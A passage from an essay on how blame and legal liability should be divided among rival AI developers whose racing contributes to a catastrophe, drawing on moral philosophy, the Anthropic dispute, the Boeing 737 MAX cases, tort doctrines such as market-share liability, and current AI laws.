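They also distinguish five senses of responsibility. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern the past, while obligation and virtue concern the future. There can be a responsibility gap in one sense but not in another, so a company might owe compensation for a disaster even if nobody who works there deserves blame.

Three rival developers are harder to treat as a group, because they have no common aim and nobody is in charge of them all. Van de Poel and colleagues call such a group an occasional collection if we could reasonably expect its members to organise themselves to prevent a harm. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* holds that an unorganised group bears no responsibility beyond that of its members, each of whom is responsible for failing to contribute.

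*Being implicated* describes a case with the same structure as the pressure among the three developers. A beam pins a man to the floor of a collapsed house. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear his cries and walk on because the site is dirty and the weather is bad. Lifting the beam would have taken two of them. We blame all three for his death, although none could have prevented it alone. Similarly, two of the three developers would have had to hold back to remove the pressure.

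In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call it "too quick" to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility reaches its limit. Thompson agrees that we can reject many individual excuses, but argues that even after we have blamed everyone who made a mistake, the harm can far exceed anything those people did.

### Parfit, Kutz and Young

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed the victim, so neither gunman affected whether the victim died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself.

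Parfit excluded bystanders by counting only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Any two of the three developers form such a group, so each developer belongs to one. Parfit's principle therefore supports blaming all three for the pressure.

The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that a group's action can be wrong without each member's act being wrong. A developer that stopped alone would lose its place in the race without reducing the competitive pressure, so it is unclear what reason it would have to stop. The example of the gunmen doesn't fully answer this objection, because some of our certainty about them probably comes from each gunman's intention to kill, and developers don't intend a catastrophe.

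Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, made intention central to shared responsibility. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. He holds the crews accountable because each intended to do its part in the raid, whether or not it wanted civilians to die.

Kutz's theory works well within a company. Engineers who help release a system after managers have cut its tests are taking part in that release, even if others could have done their work. The theory works less well between companies, because rivals want each other to lose and don't intend to do anything together. Kutz also considers harms without a common project, such as pollution from millions of cars, but his theory gives weaker grounds for assigning responsibility there.

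The American political theorist Iris Marion Young developed a social connection model in which people can share responsibility without sharing an intention. She asked what shoppers owe to workers in the sweatshops that make their clothes. The shoppers may have done nothing blameworthy, but they help to sustain a system that produces injustice, so they share a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together. Young separated this responsibility from blame, partly because accused people tend to defend themselves instead of helping.

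In a foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that Young's separation of responsibility from blame can't last. If someone has a duty to act and does nothing for years, we can blame them for failing in that duty. The objection seems right, and it makes Young's model more useful after a catastrophe. Rival developers share no plan, but each could have worked towards a common limit, and we can blame one that had the chance and never tried.

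### Whether one developer can be more of a cause

One way to divide blame is by how much each developer contributed to the harm. Alex Kaiserman, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a version of this idea. When several people join hands around a tree, they surround it together, so none of them surrounds it more than another, but one can contribute more to surrounding it. Similarly, Kaiserman thinks that several events cause a harm together but can contribute to different degrees, and that people who contribute freely and culpably are responsible in proportion to their contributions.

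In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio replies that a contribution can be measured in more than one way. In a dish of black beans and a little cilantro, the beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done, whereas no other herb would have given the same taste. The beans contribute more if we measure how close an ingredient comes to being sufficient for the dish, but the cilantro contributes more if we measure how close it comes to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between these measures and concludes that causal contributions have no degrees.

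A race can produce the same conflict. A giant company might do most of the spending even though its rivals would have raced without it, and a small company might make everyone hurry by announcing a release date. Victor Tadros, a philosopher at Warwick, is also sceptical, but for a moral reason. He argues that the facts that might make one contribution larger than another mostly don't matter morally, or don't matter enough to make an important difference to how much harm a person is liable to suffer.

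We can accept this scepticism and still distinguish between developers, because the risk each one imposes does come in degrees. In the three-developer example, a release under pressure carries an illustrative 1% risk of catastrophe, or 0.4% if the company runs full tests. A company that knowingly chooses the higher risk behaves worse, whether or not anything goes wrong.

Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action*, argues that someone who causes another person's act by intentionally creating the conditions for it can be fully, but not solely, to blame for that act. A developer that set out to panic its rivals into a careless release might meet Blomberg's condition, but one that only foresaw their haste wouldn't.

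### "A rival would have done the same"

The replaceability defence is the argument that an actor's conduct made no difference because someone else would have done the same. Thompson objects that if this excuse clears one person, it clears everyone who could have taken that person's place, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, assuming no other act was sufficient to produce the harm.

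A developer may defend releasing a dangerous system by saying that a rival would otherwise have released an equally dangerous one on the same day. If that is true, the release made the world no more dangerous, but the developer was still the one that put other people's lives at risk, just as a hired killer is a murderer even if the client had a second killer waiting. The defence is also seldom entirely true, and this matters because if the rival would have needed another six months, someone might have found the system's flaw in that time.

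Developers usually can't be certain what a rival would do. Suppose a release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and there is a 90% chance that a rival would make an equivalent release if the developer held back. By going ahead, the developer adds a tenth of that risk, or one chance in 1,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is a thousand deaths on average, so the developer's contribution is not negligible.

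A developer may also defend its release by saying that it is more careful than its rival. It then has to show that the rival would hold back because of the release, not only that the rival would go ahead without it. Suppose the developer's release carries a 0.4% risk because it runs full tests, and the rival's carries 1%. If the rival releases its system regardless, the total risk rises to about 1.4%. The developer's release reduces the total only if it lowers the chance of the rival's release by more than 40 percentage points.

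The defence is weakest when the developers using it create the pressure they cite. Each of the three developers might predict that the other two will race, and race for that reason. The predictions then come true, but only because all three developers acted on them. If any two had held back, the pressure would have disappeared. A developer that offered to stop if the others did, and was refused, has much more right to rely on its prediction than one that never asked, because it has at least tested it.

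### "We had no choice"

The pressure defence concerns what the developer could bear to do rather than what difference its actions made. The obvious comparison is duress, which can excuse someone who does wrong under a threat of death or serious injury if they had no reasonable way out and a person of ordinary firmness would have given in.

Competition rarely comes close to the kind of threat that excuses wrongdoing. A company that slows down may lose customers or investors, or even go out of business, but nobody will be killed for running another month of tests. The company also chose to enter the race, and people who recklessly expose themselves to threats have a weaker claim to be excused.

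Thompson advises us not to take officials literally when they say they had no choice, because they usually mean that they didn't choose their options. Aristotle described a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. We don't blame the captain for losing the cargo. But a developer that cuts its tests to protect its sales is doing something closer to the reverse, since it endangers lives to avoid a commercial loss.

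Having few options can still reduce blame, so we have to ask which options were realistic. Thompson gives the example of regulators who may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water but could have demanded more spending on safety in return. Similarly, a developer might have been unable to leave the race without going bankrupt but still able to run its tests in full.

Within a company, the options depend on a person's position. Executives can delay a release, while a junior tester mostly can't but may be able to object, warn outsiders or resign. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. His resignation doesn't show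 that every employee could afford to leave. Resigning also may not slow the work, since the company can hire someone else, but a public warning gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack.

Some senior people have spoken up without leaving their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who supported an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Their support weakens the claim that competition forced them to keep quiet. It also counts in their favour, because agreed limits would relieve the pressure on every company, but it doesn't excuse a leader who cuts tests in the meantime.

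### The dispute over Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a public challenge to the company called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, which builds better AI, could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules, and they conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

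*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Kutz also signed. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that there were more than 1,000 signatures by November 24 and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion. Constantin summarises the organisers' three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

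The introduction to the statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but says that only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to advance its ambitions. If that charge is true, it adds to the company's blame regardless of its causal share, because people may have worked for Anthropic or trusted it on a false understanding. However, the statement itself is a single paragraph and offers no evidence for the charge.

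Anthropic could hardly claim it didn't know about the risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the company's warnings to Congress about biological weapons and notes that Amodei, Kaplan and two other founders signed a statement on the risk of extinction. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the same statement, so they can't claim ignorance either. Blaming Anthropic more just because it warns people more often would be a mistake, since companies could then reduce their blame by keeping quiet.

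Anthropic argues that it should build at the frontier because powerful AI is coming regardless, and it is better for safety-focused developers to lead than to leave the field to others. The company calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage that the forum user kouteiheika quoted. Coxon described the same reasoning less kindly, telling the public that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly".

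This is a justification rather than an excuse, because Anthropic claims that its choice makes the outcome better, not that it had no choice. It therefore has to pass the test for a careful developer by displacing enough dangerous work by others, or making that work safe enough, to outweigh the risk it adds and any haste it provokes. It might do so by developing safety methods that rivals copy, or by persuading governments to act. But its sincere confidence in its own care is weak evidence that it passes, because Tan found the same confidence among the heads of OpenAI and xAI, and the three companies can't all be the most careful.

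Anthropic's record on government rules is mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Amodei has stood apart from the industry by calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. In October 2026, however, the press obtained a bill that Anthropic had drafted for US lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A 1% risk like the one in the three-developer example might not count as imminent. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the draft didn't include everything the company would like in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*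 (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises that response.

Anthropic is betting that AI development is safer if it takes part than if it leaves the work to rivals. Nobody has measured what those rivals would have done without Anthropic, so the bet may be right or wrong. Since the people who bear the risk never agreed to it, Anthropic should have to produce evidence for its bet, and so should any other developer that makes the same argument.

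### The case for racing and the case against it

The fullest arguments about racing concern countries, though much of the reasoning applies to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) begins by reconstructing the case for racing. Supporters of racing believe that someone could build AGI soon, that whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else, that an authoritarian state might use that power to end free elections and entrench its rule, and that rivals are already racing or will be. They also argue that delaying AGI could delay cures for diseases, and that slowing AI down would slow safety work, because safety researchers need the most capable systems both to study and to help with the research.

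Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the dispute as a table of payoffs, and warn that only the order of the numbers means much:

| What we do | What the rival does | Value to us, for supporters of racing | Value to us, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Races | 2 | 1 |

In the third column, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Solving alignment alone would remove only one of them, an AI that takes over against its makers' wishes. It would not stop a dictator from misusing an obedient system, or a frightened country from starting a war to prevent its rival from getting one. Laws and treaties against such dangers take time, and racing leaves less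 time both for them and for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

The value of racing alone is lowered from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A rival slightly behind could catch up, steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

These revisions alone don't make holding back the better choice. In the last column, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. So the case against racing also depends on the claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival would certainly race if we did. Racing is then worth 1 to us, and holding back is worth more only if it lowers the chance that the rival races to below two-thirds.

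Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint could have such an effect, because racing convinces opponents that they must race too, which risks making it "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They also propose influencing the rival through deterrence and enforceable agreements. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, which they consider unrealistic. In 2025 they concluded that no race to AGI was under way, because they saw little government investment in cutting-edge systems and many leading models that anyone could download. This is better evidence about governments than about the leading companies, which compete openly for customers and investors.

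Someone who accepts the case for racing can still be to blame for how they race. The argument gives a reason to stay ahead of a particular rival, but doesn't justify skipping a test when the lead is comfortable. It also gives American companies no obvious reason to race one another, since the rival they fear is an authoritarian state.

### A division for the three developers

To see how these considerations combine, suppose that one of the three developers, A, cut its tests and released the system that caused the catastrophe. B cut its tests just as much, but its releases happened to do no harm. C ran full tests and publicly offered to slow down if the others would, but they refused and C kept racing. All three knew the danger.

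By Chockler and Halpern's formula, each has the same degree of responsibility for the pressure. Their blame is not the same.

A deserves the most blame. It is responsible for the release as well as for its part in the pressure, and the pressure excuses little, because A could have run the tests. A also can't say that the others would have raced anyway, because C had offered to stop, and the race would have ended if A and B had accepted.

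B is not to blame for A's flaw or for A's decision to cut tests. But B refused the same offer and took the same risk with its own releases, so its conduct was as reckless as A's, and the two differ only in luck. That difference gives the victims good reason to demand an answer from A first, but it hardly justifies thinking better of the people who run B.

C deserves the least blame, but still some. It helped sustain the pressure, its containment was weaker than it should have been, and it could have left the race. Still, its claim that leaving would have changed nothing is much more credible than the same claim from A or B, because C had asked the others. If C had made the offer only for publicity, knowing the others would refuse, it would lose most of this credit.

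The facts of the catastrophe could change part of this division. If it was one of the two in ten that would have happened without the pressure, B and C are responsible for helping to create a danger that might have caused the deaths, but not for the deaths themselves. If full tests would have missed the flaw, A's decision to cut them was still reckless, but it didn't cause the catastrophe.

Blame within A depends on who could have acted differently. An executive who shortened the tests over a tester's written objection deserves far more blame than the tester, who knew as much about the danger but couldn't stop the release. A director who never asked how long the tests had taken is also to blame, because asking was part of the job.

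## How the law treats indirect contributors

The director who never asked about the tests may deserve blame but not owe the victims damages. To win damages for negligence, victims generally have to prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm that the law compensates. Each requirement excludes some contributors, and indirect contributors are the easiest to exclude.

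### From causing to being liable

Lawyers divide causation into cause in fact and proximate cause. Courts usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a civil case, the victims have to show only that it probably would not have. Proximate cause concerns whether the conduct and the harm are connected closely enough to make the defendant liable.

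In the *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022), Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas applied both parts to the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had admitted conspiring to defraud the FAA. Relatives of the dead wanted the rights of crime victims, which include a right to confer with prosecutors, so they had to show that the fraud had caused the crashes. Boeing had hidden from the FAA's training specialists that its redesign let MCAS activate during take-off and landing. Had the specialists known, they would have required more rigorous training than the short computer course they approved. O'Connor found that the crashes would not have happened without the fraud. The fraud didn't have to be the only cause, because the but-for test is "not a quest for sole cause".

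To prove proximate cause, the relatives had to show that Boeing could have foreseen this general type of harm, though not necessarily the exact sequence of events. CBS News' *Boeing crashes* reports that O'Connor found that the crashes were a foreseeable consequence of the conspiracy.

An event that comes between the conduct and the harm can break the causal connection. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian, and lightning strikes her as paramedics wheel her to the ambulance. She would not have been there without the driver, but the driver isn't liable for the harm from the lightning. Another person's deliberate act often breaks the connection too, as in Hart and Honoré's example of a man who pours oil on a dying fire. A foreseeable mistake usually doesn't break it, so a manufacturer that doesn't tell pilots about a system has a weak defense if it argues that they mishandled the system.

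Judges decide where to draw the line partly on policy grounds. In 1959 a badly moored ship drifted down the Buffalo River and struck another, and the two brought down a bridge and dammed the river. The courts let the owners of flooded land recover their losses, but not the companies that paid extra because their cargo was stuck, even though both groups' losses passed the but-for test. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, has since proposed the term "scope of liability" in place of "proximate cause", because the issue isn't really causation.

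### Why competition drops out

A victim of developer A's catastrophic release who blames competitive pressure can't sue the market, so they would have to sue a competitor, B, and argue that B's haste made A hurry. B would reply that competing is lawful. In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow* (1892), the House of Lords held that shipowners who had cut their prices to drive a rival out of the China tea trade were not liable to the rival, since they had used no unlawful means. The victim of an AI catastrophe is a bystander rather than a rival, but would still need to identify a duty that B had breached by racing. Governments generally want companies to compete, and antitrust law may stop developers from agreeing to slow down.

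B could also argue that A's managers freely decided to cut the tests, and that their decision came between B's conduct and the harm. B could add that, under the but-for test, it did not create the pressure, since A and C would have raced without it.

Courts are stricter with the company that gave in to the pressure. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard a warning, but almost no tug owners supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, A couldn't defend its short tests by showing that its rivals' tests were just as short.

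Victims therefore cannot sue anyone else for the competitive pressure on A, and A cannot use that pressure as an excuse. This is sensible for people seeking compensation, who need one identifiable defendant. It does little about the pressure itself, except by making it more expensive to give in.

### Three rules for several contributors

Courts do have ways of dealing with several wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, each defendant whose wrong contributed to a single, indivisible harm owes the victim the full amount, and one who pays can usually seek a contribution from the others. *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987) shows how far this can go. Aloysia Wood was driving a car on a Disney ride when her fiancé rammed it from behind. A jury put 14% of the fault on her, 85% on him and 1% on Disney, and set the damages at $75,000. Disney had to pay everything except her own share:

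(100% − 14%) × $75,000 = $64,500

When one wrongdoer can't pay, the rule makes the other wrongdoers bear the loss instead of the victim. Many American states, including Florida, where Wood sued, have since restricted the rule because it can seem unfair to a defendant with 1% of the fault.

Courts have also relaxed the but-for test for harm that had more than one sufficient cause. When a railway's fire merged with another fire and burned a farmer's property, the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material element in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have caused the same damage.

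Market-share liability deals with victims who can't tell whose product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and the daughter later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she couldn't identify the one that had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue several of them, provided that together they had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. A company that couldn't prove its innocence would pay in proportion to its sales. With damages of $1 million, for illustration, a company with a fifth of the market would owe

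20% × $1 million = $200,000

Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done, even though nobody could match a company to a patient.

British judges went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Science couldn't identify the exposure responsible, so no worker could prove a case against any one employer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it limited each employer to a share. For a worker with 40 years of equal exposure, 10 of them with one employer, and damages of £200,000, that employer would owe

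10/40 × £200,000 = £50,000

Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so the same employer now owes the full £200,000 and has to recover the rest from the others. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to an employer that had raised a woman's risk by only 18%. The formula for the probability of necessity gives about 15% for an increase of that size. Judges have kept the exception narrow because this is far below the "more likely than not" standard that courts usually require.

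None of the three rules applies easily to B and C. Market-share liability helps victims who can't tell whose product harmed them, but A's victims know whose system harmed them. The merged-fires rule would help against B's claim that the others would have raced anyway. But the railway, the drug companies and the employers had all allegedly breached a duty to the person who was harmed, and entering a race breaches no duty to A's victims. Even B's reckless releases wronged mainly the people those releases endangered.

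### A farmer in Peru and a power company in Germany

A German court has considered making a company pay for a shared danger without first showing that it broke the law. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that melting glaciers are filling. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, whose power plants had produced about 0.38% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he asked for the same percentage of the cost of protecting his property, roughly €17,000. This implies a total of about €4.5 million:

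0.38% × €4.5 million ≈ €17,000

The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected the claim in May 2025 but accepted most of its legal basis. According to the press release reproduced in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), the judges held that a large emitter could have to pay for preventive measures in proportion to its share of emissions. Causation was easier to establish than in a suit over a flood that had already happened, because Lliuya needed to show only that RWE had added to the risk. Without RWE's emissions, the risk would have been slightly lower.

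RWE argued that its 0.38% share was too small to matter. The court held that the share should be compared with those of other contributors, and by that standard RWE was one of the world's largest emitters. This also addressed the concern that everyone could sue everyone, because an ordinary person's emissions are too small to create liability. The judges held that RWE could have foreseen the danger from the mid-1960s, since a company of its size has to keep up with the science. They also rejected the defence that its plants had permits, because a permit settles what a company owes the state but doesn't oblige a neighbour, even one in Peru, to put up with the harm.

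The claim failed because the danger to Lliuya's house was too small. Court-appointed experts put the chance that floodwater would reach it within 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to damage the structure. Lliuya's expert wanted to multiply the probability by between two and four to allow for a warming climate. The court refused, and added that even the adjusted risk would be under 5%, which was still too low. Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) criticises this finding because the experts excluded rockfalls and projected past frequencies into a warmer future.

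The ruling's importance for later cases is disputed. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the passages on liability are not binding, because the court didn't need them to dismiss the claim. Verfassungsblog replies that German courts often follow such reasoning anyway. Both are right, and a case brought by someone closer to the water would be a better test.

Three leading AI companies would clearly count as large compared with other contributors. But the court could divide the cost because every tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. Competitive pressure has no such unit, so a judge would have to choose between spending, market share, release dates and other measures, which could rank the companies differently.

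The 1% threshold is also a poor fit for catastrophes. A release under pressure in the three-developer example carries the same illustrative 1% risk that Hamm considered too remote, although the expected harm would be enormous. Thirty such releases would carry a combined risk of about 26%, but a court asked to stop one of them might see only the 1%. (The Hamm judges were dealing with a few centimetres of water, and might not have applied the same figure to a disaster that could kill thousands.)

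### The International Court of Justice on many contributors

Two months later, in a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice also considered whether one state can be held responsible for a harm that many have caused. The court rejected both the argument by some governments that causation was impossible to establish for such a diffuse harm and the argument by others that judges should presume it. A state seeking compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage it suffered, and judges must assess this case by case.

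The court split that assessment into two steps. The first is to establish whether climate change caused an event or trend, which scientists can often do. The claimant then has the harder task of showing how far a particular state's conduct caused the resulting damage. A state cannot defend itself by pointing to other contributors. An injured state can pursue one contributor without suing the others, and a court can allocate part of the damage to each. If the evidence leaves the exact amount uncertain, judges may in exceptional cases award a lump sum within the range the evidence supports.

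More importantly for risk factors, the court held that a state is responsible if it breaches an obligation, for example by failing to regulate private companies with due diligence, even if the breach causes no damage. The state must then stop the breach and may have to promise not to repeat it. Causation must be shown only when someone claims compensation. The opinion applies to states and rests on obligations that treaties and custom already impose. Governments have no comparable treaty on racing to build AI, so there would be far fewer obligations to which the same reasoning could apply.

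### The 737 MAX in court

The 737 MAX cases show how differently the law can treat contributors along the same causal path. In January 2021 the US government charged Boeing with one crime, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed the same day to defer prosecution. Boeing accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $1.77 billion to its airline customers, $500 million to the families of the dead, and a penalty of $243.6 million, which was less than a tenth of the total.

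| Defendant | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Criminal conspiracy charge, 2021 | Deferred, revived, then dismissed in November 2025 |
| Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot | Fraud charges, 2021 | Acquitted in March 2022 |
| Boeing | Civil claims by victims' families | Nearly all settled, with a few jury awards |

Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, according to Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*. The jury did not find enough evidence that he meant to deceive the FAA, and one juror called the case more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". Seven months later, O'Connor found that Boeing's fraud had caused the crashes. The two results are compatible, because the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt about one man's intentions, while O'Connor relied on Boeing's admission and needed only a balance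 of probabilities. They also illustrate the problem of many hands, since the company admitted a crime but no individual was convicted of it.

The criminal case continued for three more years. In May 2024, prosecutors declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the court rejected the deal that December. In May 2025, prosecutors agreed not to prosecute in return for Boeing paying or investing another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November because he believed he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected the families'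 challenge in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the Ethiopian crash, had also refused to settle her civil claim. Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that she heard Boeing admit in open court that it was fully responsible for the crash. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded her family $29 million. Another had awarded Samya Stumo's family $49.5 million in May, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Most other families settled on terms that remain secret.

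Nobody was held responsible for the competition itself. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists the pressure to compete with Airbus first among the House committee's five themes. O'Connor's order mentions commercial pressure only as a motive, in that Boeing wanted to spare itself and its customers the cost of simulator training. Airbus had done nothing wrong by building a more efficient aircraft, and neither had American Airlines by ordering it. The criminal case started from an alleged crime several steps later in the chain of causes.

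### What the AI laws require

AI laws fall on both sides of the distinction the International Court of Justice drew. Some compensate victims who can show that a system harmed them, while others require developers to take precautions whether or not anything goes wrong.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Does anyone have to prove causation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (revised) | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Yes, but courts can sometimes presume it |
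| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Yes, but it would have made this easier |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | No |

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to show that the developer was careless, but they do have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

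Under the directive, A would owe its victims full compensation even if B's conduct had contributed to the harm, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The victims would have no claim against B, because B's product hurt nobody. A could avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the flaw, though countries can restrict this defence.

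The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence. If a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, judges could have presumed that the breach led to what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore remain under national law, where victims may have to prove every causal link themselves.

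The AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, without showing that anyone was harmed. In the three-developer example, it could act against B as readily as against A if both had neglected the same duty, whatever the outcome.

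California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow their published plans, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, but the act gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are tiny for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The EU's maximum fine is much larger at 3% of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

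All three safety laws treat each company separately. They can penalise a developer that breaks its own promises under pressure, but not one that complies while pushing its rivals to rush.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Damages deter carelessness only up to the amount a company can pay. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof", and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a defendant has too little reason to take care. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and that A is worth $1 trillion. Running full tests lowers the risk of a release under pressure from 1% to 0.4%, so the expected savings are

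for everyone: 0.6% × $10 trillion = $60 billion

for A: 0.6% × $1 trillion = $6 billion

If the delay would cost A $10 billion in lost business, A would do better financially to skip the tests, even though they are worth $60 billion to everyone combined. Making A strictly liable wouldn't change this, because A's assets limit what it can pay, whatever the standard of proof.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a catastrophe, courts should charge the company for that risk. Punitive damages in the smaller case would cover the harm that nobody could collect for after a catastrophe. In the example, A can't pay for $9 trillion of the damage, so a 1% chance of catastrophe carries an expected $90 billion in unpaid damage. If one release in five caused a smaller accident of this kind, A would have to pay an extra $450 billion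 for each accident. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so a court could hardly award this much without new legislation. Weil's proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, and some catastrophes might come without warning.

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. An insurer that had to cover a developer's releases would want to inspect the tests and could charge more if they were short. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion either, and pricing a risk that has never materialised is largely guesswork.

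The United States addresses a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each has a financial reason to care how safely the others run. A similar pool for AI would make B and C pay towards A's catastrophe without proof that they contributed to it. It might also give the others a reason to accept C's offer to slow down. But $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of the damage in the example, and a pool large enough to cover the rest would bankrupt every company in it.

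Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules have an advantage over lawsuits when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably not be sued. A regulator can fine A for skipping a test, or stop the release, while A still has money to lose.

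## Deciding who must act on the factor beforehand

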